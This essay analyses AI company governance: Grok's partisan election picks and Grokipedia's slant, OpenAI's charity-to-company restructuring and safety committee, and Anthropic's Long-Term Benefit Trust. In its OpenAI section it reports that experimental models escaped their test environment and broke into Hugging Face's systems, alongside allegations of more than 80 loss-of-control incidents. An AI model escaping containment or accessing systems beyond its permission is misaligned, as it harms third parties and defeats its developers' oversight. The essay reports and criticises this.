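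A later test found a much stronger lean in the other direction. In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 congressional and governors' races. It asked three times per race through the developer interface, with web search on, and told the models not to hedge. The counts are based on data in 林 (2026), *AI也有政黨傾向？*.

| Answer | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
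|---|---|---|
| Republican | 952 | 29 |
| Democrat | 86 | 1,082 |
| Other candidate | 24 | 13 |
| Refused | 375 | 313 |

News reports said that Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, but that figure counts only answers that picked a major-party candidate. With refusals included, Grok recommended a Republican 66% of the time and GPT recommended a Democrat 75% of the time. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) notes that the consumer apps refused the same question, that OpenAI said the test doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT, and that Grok's developer didn't respond in time.

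Grok's preference seems to come largely from what it searches for and finds. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of its answers and posts from X in 41%, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026). In a trial of 30 races without search, Grok refused 27 times and chose the Democrat in the other three, whereas GPT still chose the Democrat 24 times. Convovo also found that each request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens (fragments of text) that the researchers could not read or remove. Only the company knows whether these are ordinary instructions for using the search tool or something more political.

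A voting recommendation isn't true or false, so these tests measure slant rather than truthfulness. To test accuracy, Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error. That figure combines all four chatbots, but it suggests that none of them is reliable about elections.

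Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia that xAI's model writes, allows a closer comparison because Wikipedia covers the same subjects. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) examines the biographies of 1,614 politicians, using a language classifier to estimate whether each sentence's author supports conservatives or liberals. For politicians who had served in Congress, it compares this lean with their voting records. Each unit to the right on the voting scale was associated with an increase in conservative lean of 0.437 on Grokipedia and 0.210 on Wikipedia. Grokipedia makes conservatives' biographies sound more conservative and liberals' more liberal than Wikipedia does, perhaps because the model writes about politicians in their supporters' voice.

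Koch and Posztos found no sign that Grokipedia favoured Musk's allies. The biographies of 27 Republicans in races where his political fund had spent heavily shifted right by 0.172, against 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similar races, a difference that could easily be chance. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, do give one example of an entry, on the British politician Keir Starmer, that repeats an accusation Musk has made. They also found that Grokipedia relies on weaker sources about politicians than Wikipedia does. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, describe earlier research that found mostly left-leaning framings in both encyclopedias, though Grokipedia was modestly but consistently further right.

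### From benefit corporation to part of SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC, with a duty to have a positive impact on society and the environment. Nevada's requirements for such companies are stricter than Delaware's. According to The Decoder, an outsider must assess the company's impact every year, and the company must publish a report.

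xAI had given up this status by 9 May 2024, little more than a year after its founding, as CNBC discovered from state records in August 2025. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* adds that xAI had failed to deliver the yearly reports, and that Musk's own lawyer was still calling it a public benefit corporation in May 2025. So xAI was an ordinary company during all the episodes of 2025. Keeping the old form might not have prevented them, since a duty to benefit society says nothing specific about truth. A published outside assessment would have been useful, but xAI didn't supply one even when the law required it.

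SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026. Musk led both companies, so he kept the final say over Grok. According to press reports from before the merger, he held about 42% of SpaceX's shares and 79% of its votes. xAI's investors received SpaceX shares, so they can no longer sell their stake in Grok separately from the rocket and satellite business. Grok can also draw on revenue from launches and satellite internet, so losing a few customers over a biased answer does less financial harm.

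The merger may help people Grok harms, because they can try to sue a much richer company, as New Mexico is doing. But it hasn't removed the commercial pressure. According to *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026), Musk told the staff of Cursor, a coding-tool company SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion, in August 2026 that xAI had "fallen behind" and that he wasn't used to losing.

### Who could judge

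Musk wants to minimise the gap between what the AI thinks is true and what is actually true. Developers can't train on this gap directly, because they have no list of everything that is true. They train on reference answers that somebody has chosen. If *b* is the model's confidence in a claim, *r* the confidence that the reference answers express, and *t* the confidence that the evidence justifies, then

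*|b − t| ≤ |b − r| + |r − t|*

Training reduces the first term on the right. The second is the error of whoever chose the reference answers, and training on those answers can't reduce it. If an owner assigns 90% probability to a claim that deserves only 40%, a perfectly trained model will assign it 90% too. The owner won't notice the error, because the model's answer matches his own. When the model's answer differs from his, he may conclude that the model is wrong, as Musk did when he accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". He may sometimes be right, but someone else has to check whether he is.

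Customers can provide some of the pressure for truthful answers. Schaul reports that people in the study with 10,000 raters preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party's position, so a company that wanted to please the most users would have a reason to resist its owner's slant. Customers are worse at catching factual errors. Forum AI found that the answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain hidden errors, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

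Researchers and journalists produced nearly all the evidence above without needing xAI's permission. They aren't perfectly independent. The *Washington Post*, for example, has a content partnership with OpenAI, although OpenAI's model looked the most biased in its test. Their methods are also new. *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* (Hsu) reports that a group of academics who track what chatbots tell voters consider it too early for definitive conclusions about bias or accuracy. A bigger limitation is that, as outsiders, researchers and journalists can count Grok's recommendations but can't read its hidden instructions.

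Another option is to rely on people who disagree with one another. X already does this with Community Notes, which adds a correction to a post only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. This makes it hard for one side to control the process, but it produces no verdict when the two sides can't agree.

A government could compel a company to open its records, but many people would trust a state arbiter of truth even less than they trust Musk. Trump has signed an order requiring AI models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and Schaul reports that Democrats fear it will tilt the models to the right. Brookings warns that pressure to please officials by making chatbots lean conservative would undermine trust in the chatbots. An official definition of truth would also bind every chatbot, so users who disliked it could not avoid it by switching to a rival, as Grok's users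 can now.

This objection is strong against letting officials rule on what chatbots say, but much weaker against a law that requires companies to record the instructions they give chatbots and show them to independent auditors. An auditor can establish who changed a prompt, when, and whether the published version matches the one in use, without taking a position on South Africa or the Democrats. Such an audit would have been enough to expose the changes of February and May 2025, which xAI disowned. It wouldn't have settled whether telling Grok to distrust the media made it more or less truthful. The best available check on that is many competing testers, none with the power to impose an answer.

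## OpenAI: a charity that became an investor-owned company

xAI gave up its legal duty to benefit society without announcing it, and the public found out more than a year later. OpenAI could not have done this. It began as a charity, and a charity that wants to hand its work to investors has to satisfy the state officials who supervise it. The negotiation took about a year and left OpenAI with an unusual mixture of owners and overseers. What changed at each stage was who could say no to the company's managers.

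### The charity and the capped profit

OpenAI incorporated in Delaware as a nonprofit in 2015. Its early tax filings, which Willison has compared year by year, describe its work as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies the charity's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". The state's attorney general represents those beneficiaries, but in practice only the board could tell the managers to stop.

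Donations did not keep up with the cost of computing, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. It advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". The charity's board still controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not take part in some votes.

OpenAI also limited what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and later investors had lower limits. Someone who invested $10 million in the first round could therefore collect up to $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $1.2 billion, the extra $200 million would go to the charity. If it came to $300 million, a thirtyfold return, the investor would keep all of it. The cap was meant for the possibility that OpenAI would build something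 so valuable that its owners would otherwise collect a noticeable part of the world's income.

In November 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no details. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

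The staff and Microsoft reversed the board's decision without having a vote. A board can't run an AI company without engineers and computers, so those who supply them can block its decisions, whatever its legal powers. But the episode is a poor test of whether a charity's board could stop a company over safety. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concern about safety or the pace of development. The board also explained itself so badly that employees who cared about the mission had little reason to support it. Some might have done so if it had publicly identified a specific danger.

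### What the charity traded away

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the charity's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, while the charity would own some shares and fund work in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, objected. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control, and it completed a revised restructuring on 28 October. The table draws on the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

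| | 2019 to 2025 | OpenAI's first proposal | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's power over the company | Managed it | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints the directors and must approve safety and security decisions |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Does the charity govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
| Charity's financial claim | About 2% of the equity and all profits above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26% and a right to more shares later |

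OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Under the earlier terms, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, so the charity could have decided never to sell the most powerful system OpenAI built. The charity can now object only on safety or security grounds, or by replacing the directors.

After the restructuring, the charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owned 26% of the company, Microsoft owned 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest, according to Fortune (2026). CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) notes that the Foundation's share, worth about $130 billion, made it one of the richest charities in the world. In exchange for the share, the Foundation gave up its claim to profits above the caps.

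Whether this was a good trade depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. Suppose that the caps on what investors and staff could receive had added up to $1 trillion, and that the charity received 2% of all payouts until the others hit those caps. (OpenAI hasn't published the real total.)

| Total paid to all owners over time | Charity's part under the old terms | Charity's part with a 26% stake |
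|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With these numbers, the Foundation gets more under the new terms if OpenAI pays out less than about $1.35 trillion, and much less above that amount. So the restructuring benefits the Foundation if OpenAI becomes a very large ordinary company, but hurts it if AI transforms the economy and OpenAI takes much of the gain, which is the situation the caps were designed for.

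The Foundation's right to more shares would narrow the gap if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares the Foundation would get. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this right gives the charity a reason to prefer speed when the public needs caution. The concern is fair, although a charity that owned a quarter of the company would have much the same reason without the right to more shares.

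### What the charity kept

The two attorneys general agreed not to object in return for a set of commitments. Under the most important one, set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company's directors must consider only the mission when they deal with safety and security, and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders".

This is much stricter than the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation, which lets a board decide that a model's expected revenue justifies some danger to outsiders. OpenAI's board must not consider the revenue at all. In the earlier example of the $30 billion precaution, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore how little it saved the owners and judge it by its value to humanity.

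The rule covers only safety and security. Directors can still balance the mission against shareholders' interests when they decide how OpenAI lobbies legislators, which Not For Private Gain criticizes, and presumably when they decide whether ChatGPT should carry advertisements. Outsiders can't tell exactly which decisions the rule covers, because OpenAI has not published the contract that defines its scope.

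Fortune also reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit management at Tufts University, told Fortune that it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when neither mission statement includes it. That seems overstated, because the agreement has a separate safety clause that California can ask a court to enforce regardless of the tax filings.

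The Foundation has the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Shareholders can remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. With the ownership shares of October 2025 and one vote per share, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take about 90% of the other shareholders' votes, so Microsoft could block it by siding with the Foundation. Such a removal is therefore fairly unlikely, at least until the Foundation's stake becomes much smaller.

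A larger weakness is that the Foundation's right to appoint directors depends on a special class of shares, which its own board can give up. Most of that board's members are also directors of the company. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to any change that would end its sole right of appointment, so Bonta's office would have that long to study the change and go to court.

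The last main concession concerns the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board. The committee may order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own tests. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot be a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings. The company also had to adopt OpenAI's 2018 charter as its guiding principles. The charter addresses the problem of races between developers by promising that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start helping, any other project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. But Not For Private Gain notes that this promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it may not be legally binding.

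### The committee's record

The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in court in 2026 that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that nobody at the company had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), which had opposed the restructuring, calls this encouraging but points out that the public doesn't know when the delays happened or why. Kolter was describing his own committee's work, though he did so under oath. A short delay also costs the company far less than a cancelled product, so the lack of resistance shows little about how managers would react if the committee refused to allow a release.

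GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back in September 2026, looks like a better test. Cancelling it must have cost OpenAI a good deal of revenue, and Ray reports that the company confirmed it would not release the model at all. But OpenAI's managers seem to have made the decision themselves, so the case doesn't show whether the committee could force such a decision on them.

The committee's independence depends on who oversees it. For most of the first year, Kolter was the only member of the Foundation's board who wasn't also a director of the company. In July 2026, OpenAI added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. According to Not For Private Gain, each runs a company that is a significant customer of OpenAI.

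The same people must therefore think only of humanity on safety questions and weigh shareholders' interests on everything else. They must take yearly training on the difference, which may help someone who is confused about their duties but can't do much for someone who must judge whether a model is safe on the same day they worked on a fundraising plan that depends on its release.

In September 2026, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its own board but not the company's. He also sits on the safety committee. Christiano worked at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback there, a standard method of training chatbots. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI,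 was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that his appointment was not an endorsement of OpenAI's practices.

A company that wanted a compliant overseer would hardly have chosen Christiano. But *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review of the agreement's first year, calculates that only two of the Foundation's eleven directors now sit outside the company's board, the minimum that the agreement required. It also suggests that OpenAI timed the appointment to answer criticism of its safety record. Even if that is true, Christiano could still be an independent overseer. The two outside directors can't outvote the other nine, but they can read what the committee receives, and either could resign and explain why. A public resignation by Christiano would probably influence OpenAI's staff, and the company's directors have known since 2023 how much staff opinion matters.

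The committee may lack the means to do its job. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence, as of September 2026, that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company, though it had hired people to give money away. The Foundation also had no chief executive. A committee without staff has to rely on information the company chooses to collect, which matters most when the company hasn't noticed a problem.

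That happened in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models got out of their testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that staff had linked suspicious activity to the test in June but advised that stopping it "was not required". Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI has since assigned the committee to oversee its investigation.

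The models had not been released, so a power to halt releases could not have prevented the incident. The committee also has authority over how OpenAI develops its models, but to use it, members would need to know what happens inside the laboratory from week to week. Any arrangement that treats release as the moment of danger has this serious gap. The profit motive is only part of the problem, since a charity that tested the same models as carelessly would have had the same accident.

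OpenAI's written rules had also fallen behind its technology. Its Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, sets out when a model is safe enough to release but gives no safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, the highest level. OpenAI was supposed to add these before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain complains that the company rated its Astra model critical for cyber operations before updating the document. OpenAI paused some training and testing, and promised in August to write the missing rules. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that the committee has the final say on releases, including Astra's in early September.

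OpenAI promised California a fully public report at least once a year, which goes beyond Delaware's reporting rules and should have made all this easier to judge. The first anniversary of the restructuring passed on 28 October 2026, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a report by early December. The agreement sets no exact date, so a report covering the first year could still come.

### Musk v. Altman

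Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and funded it in its early years, asked the courts to decide whether it had abandoned its mission. He sued OpenAI and Altman in February 2024, and brought a new case in federal court that August. He claimed that they had turned the charity into a business for private gain. OpenAI called the original case "incoherent" and "frivolous". It later countersued, accusing Musk, who owned a rival AI company, of using bad-faith tactics to slow it down.

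The case went to trial in 2026 and ended in May because Musk had sued too late. The time limit for bringing a claim usually starts when a person knew, or should have known, about the alleged wrong. Musk's position was difficult from the start because OpenAI had announced its for-profit subsidiary and Microsoft's first investment in 2019, five years before he sued.

Such a time limit protects defendants from having to defend old decisions after memories have faded and documents have been lost. But it also means that a claim can fail even if it is true, so the outcome did not establish whether OpenAI had kept to its mission. A successful appeal over the deadline wouldn't settle that either, since a court would still have to hear the claim itself.

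California gives its attorney general ten years to bring an action over charitable assets, longer than private plaintiffs have, so the question of OpenAI's mission could return to court. The trial also produced useful evidence, including Kolter's testimony about the delayed models. *OpenAI Report Card* cites documents from the case as showing that several OpenAI directors and executives own shares in companies that do business with OpenAI. It reports that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all hold shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker with a $20 billion OpenAI contract. The review calls these holdings a pattern of self-dealing. They create a conflict of interest, but they don't show that OpenAI paid too much or that the people concerned took part in the decisions.

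### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the company and the Foundation in San Francisco over the July incident. He alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring they needed. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* attributes the incident to a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". This is so far only the prosecutor's side of the dispute. If Bonta can prove it, the case would be the clearest example so far of a commercial incentive overriding a legal duty to put safety first.

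Bonta also alleges that OpenAI has obstructed his investigation. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of AI agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, and that it had publicly disclosed 27. The gap looks bad, though much depends on what counts as an incident, because a company that carefully records minor failures will report more of them to investigators than one that doesn't.

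OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit seems to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct what its models did, including by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening safeguards. He also said the company would keep working with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

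Bonta wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it surrender any profits from the alleged violations. He also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court treated 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together, a negligible sum for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A different way of counting violations could produce a much larger total. Even so, the orders and the claim on profits matter more, because they could affect what OpenAI does next and whether it profits from carelessness.

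The lawsuit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which apply equally to companies that were never charities. This weakens the case that OpenAI's special structure is what protects the public. Jennings and Bonta spent a year securing a duty that binds only OpenAI, but Bonta turned to these general laws when something went wrong. The charity that is supposed to restrain the company is also a defendant, and any penalty the charity pays will come out of money meant to benefit humanity.

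### Whether the mission required the money

OpenAI defends its transformation with a version of the argument from capital. It argues that if it fell behind for lack of money, less careful companies would build the most capable models instead, and that investors will provide enough money only if they can own ordinary shares with no limit on their returns.

The fundraising since then supports this. In 2024, under the old structure, OpenAI raised about $6.6 billion. In March 2026 it secured $122 billion, at a valuation of about $852 billion. Daiwa Institute of Research (2026), a Japanese research company, describes this round as a result of the restructuring. It was 122 times what the founders had pledged in 2015. Investors' enthusiasm for AI also grew greatly between the two rounds, so the new structure doesn't explain the whole increase. But investors did care about the restructuring. In early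 2025, a group led by the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion, a sum that would have fallen to $20 billion if OpenAI had failed to restructure by the end of the year.

The charity has gained too. Not For Private Gain puts the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion by September 2026, and the Foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society against the risks of AI. No donor would have given it that much. OpenAI also now describes its main task as making advanced AI abundant and affordable enough for everyone to benefit, which takes far more computing capacity than research alone.

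Critics reply that commercial activity, meant to fund OpenAI's mission, has replaced it. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares OpenAI with Google and Anthropic and finds that all three began from the idea that AI is too important to leave to purely corporate incentives. She argues that in practice they "move to the beat of the market" whatever their legal form, because they need so much money.

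Lévesque's conclusion that these companies resolve any tension in favour of financial interest is too strong for OpenAI's record. The committee's two delays and the cancelled Astra model are at least apparent exceptions. But they don't refute her, since a company may give up revenue in the short term to protect its reputation in the long term. OpenAI argues that building models people can trust is "essential to delivering better products". The rule that directors must ignore shareholders matters only when safety is unprofitable, and so far no public decision is clearly such a case.

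OpenAI's argument that it needed capital is also incomplete. The SoftBank deal shows that some investors would pay much more for an ordinary structure, but not that OpenAI had to stay at the frontier. The charter's promise to help a competitor implies that in some circumstances OpenAI would serve its mission better if it stopped competing. A company that has taken $122 billion from investors in one round will find that promise harder to keep than the charity of 2015 would have, because those investors bought shares expecting it to win.

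In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for an initial public offering, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). A listing would let the Foundation sell shares more easily and spend the money on its charitable work. The company's directors, including nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, would also have a share price to watch every day. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm before any listing that the Foundation will keep its right to appoint directors and that the committee will keep its power to stop a model.

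## Anthropic: a listed company with an outside trust

OpenAI has filed preliminary papers for a listing. Shares in Anthropic, the developer of Claude, have traded since 19 November 2026. The company has no parent charity. Trustees with no financial stake in it elect most of the directors, and the founders control almost every other shareholder vote.

### Competing in order to influence

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started a rival in 2021. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had already worried for years about races between developers. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes a 2017 podcast in which Amodei, then at OpenAI, hoped that AI organisations could learn to cooperate. That year Amodei hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's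 president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

Founding another competitor looks like an odd way to prevent a race. Anthropic gave its reasons in a 2023 description of its trust, and they amount to roughly this:

1. Useful safety research requires frontier models to study.
2. Commercial success helps greatly to pay for those models.
3. A developer that succeeds commercially and technically can push its rivals towards better safety practices, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top".
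4. So people who worry about AI should build it, and sell it.

Some evidence supports the third step. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for models that could pose greater dangers. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind published a similar document in May 2024. Both companies might have done so without Anthropic's example, because governments were asking for such policies, and a written policy doesn't make a model safer unless the company follows it.

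Critics object that a careful competitor still adds to the race. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much influence Anthropic would need to offset this. In one case, four teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, and none knows any team's capability, including its own. Each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. If a fifth team joins and behaves like the others, the risk rises to 60%. The newcomer would have to reduce everyone's enmity from 1 to 0.8 to bring the risk back to 50%.

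A newcomer that replaces a more reckless company does not increase the number of competing teams, and Anthropic's founders would presumably have worked on AI somewhere. But the pressure Anthropic puts on its rivals has grown. It trained the first Claude in spring 2022, kept it for research, and released it only after ChatGPT had appeared. By 2026 its models were among the most capable on sale, and other developers were trying to catch up.

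### Five classes of shares

Anthropic says it chose its unusual governance because AI might create externalities, imposing unprecedented costs on a public that can't negotiate with the company. Its status as a public benefit corporation lets directors weigh those costs but doesn't make them accountable to the people who would bear them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is meant to provide that accountability. It is a purpose trust and shares the company's purpose, the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

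Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, divides the company's shares into five classes.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
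| F (one share) | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, kept these voting rights. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which takes its seat numbers from the final prospectus, reports that the general vote elects three of the seven directors and the trust elects the other four, one of whom needs additional approval.

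The founders hold 50.1% of the vote but own only about a tenth of the company. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of the seven has about 240 million Class A shares. Founder control is common in technology, where 15 of the 31 companies that listed in America in 2025 had more than one class of share. Anthropic limits it by casting the founders' 50.1% in the same proportions as the public's votes if most of the founders can't agree. The founders also lose the 50.1% once their group has had fewer than three members for 90 days.

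The trust has no expiry date. Its trustees serve one-year terms, can renew them without limit, and choose their own successors. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation. The others are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty in October. Of the five original trustees, only Shah remains. Paul Christiano, the best-known AI safety researcher among the original five, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

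Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That matters less for choosing sensible directors than for recognising that a particular model is too dangerous, where the trustees would have to rely on somebody else's technical judgement. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

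### If the trustees wanted a delay

Suppose Anthropic has a model ready that would earn it billions of dollars. The trustees want to hold it back for six months, but the founders and investors want to release it.

The trustees can't simply order the delay. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. A *Wall Street Journal* article in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to block important decisions, but Anthropic's 2023 account mentions only a right to advance notice of certain major changes. Stokel-Walker says the prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, has explicit power to halt a release.

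So the trustees would have to work through the board. With all seven seats filled, four trust-elected directors could outvote the other three, instruct the chief executive to wait, and replace him if he refused. But in October one of the trust's four seats was empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists the three directors the trust had elected: Reed Hastings of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president; and the investor Yasmin Razavi. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so if the board had split three against three, Dario Amodei would have decided whether to release the model.

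Filling the empty seat might not be enough. One of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. When the trustees choose that director, or remove them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Stock exchange rules normally require the committee's members to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company".

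The trustees can therefore count on three votes if they are willing to replace directors who disagree with them, but they still need a fourth.

| Where the fourth vote might come from | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The designated director agrees with the trustees | The board delays the model |
| A director from the founders' side agrees | The board delays the model |
| Neither agrees, but employees back a new designated director | The board delays the model, after a fight |
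| Neither agrees, and employees reject the new director | Anthropic releases the model |

In a serious conflict, then, the employees could have the deciding vote. They know the model better than almost anyone outside the company, and some of them joined because they worry about AI. But many also own shares that a delay might make less valuable. In 2023, OpenAI's staff reversed a board decision without a formal vote, so it was realistic of Anthropic to give its staff one. Giving them a vote also makes the trustees' strongest power depend partly on persuading people the company pays.

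Investors have much less say. According to the prospectus, holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but their Class N shares carry no general vote. They could sell their shares, but if they sued to overturn a delay, the balancing duty would give them little chance of winning.

Suppliers may have more influence over Anthropic through contracts than through shares. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A long delay could make those targets harder to meet. Zinner finds that suppliers' contracts give them rights over financing and unpaid rent that their shares do not, but finds no evidence that any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

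The trustees would also have to act quickly. Finding a director, waiting for the committee and holding an employee vote all take time, and nothing in the arrangement clearly requires managers to delay the model's release in the meantime. Trustees who first heard of a danger a week before the launch would have little chance of stopping the release unless the existing directors agreed with them.

### Changing the trust itself

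The founders could also try to change the trust. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected most changes to come by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other shareholders. But it also included "failsafe" rules that allow a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained power over the board.

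In their post, loops found no such override in the company's charter as of early October 2026. Converting the trust's share into ordinary shares required the trust's consent. Any power to dissolve the trust without its consent would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus filed later that month that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Zinner's account of the final prospectus confirms that the founders can't elect the whole board alone, but doesn't make clear exactly which majorities could remove the trustees' powers.

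On this evidence, the founders probably couldn't remove the trust alone, and outside investors certainly couldn't outvote the founders in a general vote. The main threat to the trust is the founders and employees acting together. There is a decent reason to let them override it. The trustees appoint their own successors, so without an override, a trust that became incompetent or fanatical could control one of the world's most powerful companies indefinitely. But an outside check is most valuable when everyone inside the company is convinced of the same mistaken view, which is also when the founders and employees can most easily override it.

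Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust's share ceases to exist or passes to someone who doesn't support its mission. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose. But without trustees who could replace them, directors would face little more than the ordinary balancing duty.

### The money from the listing

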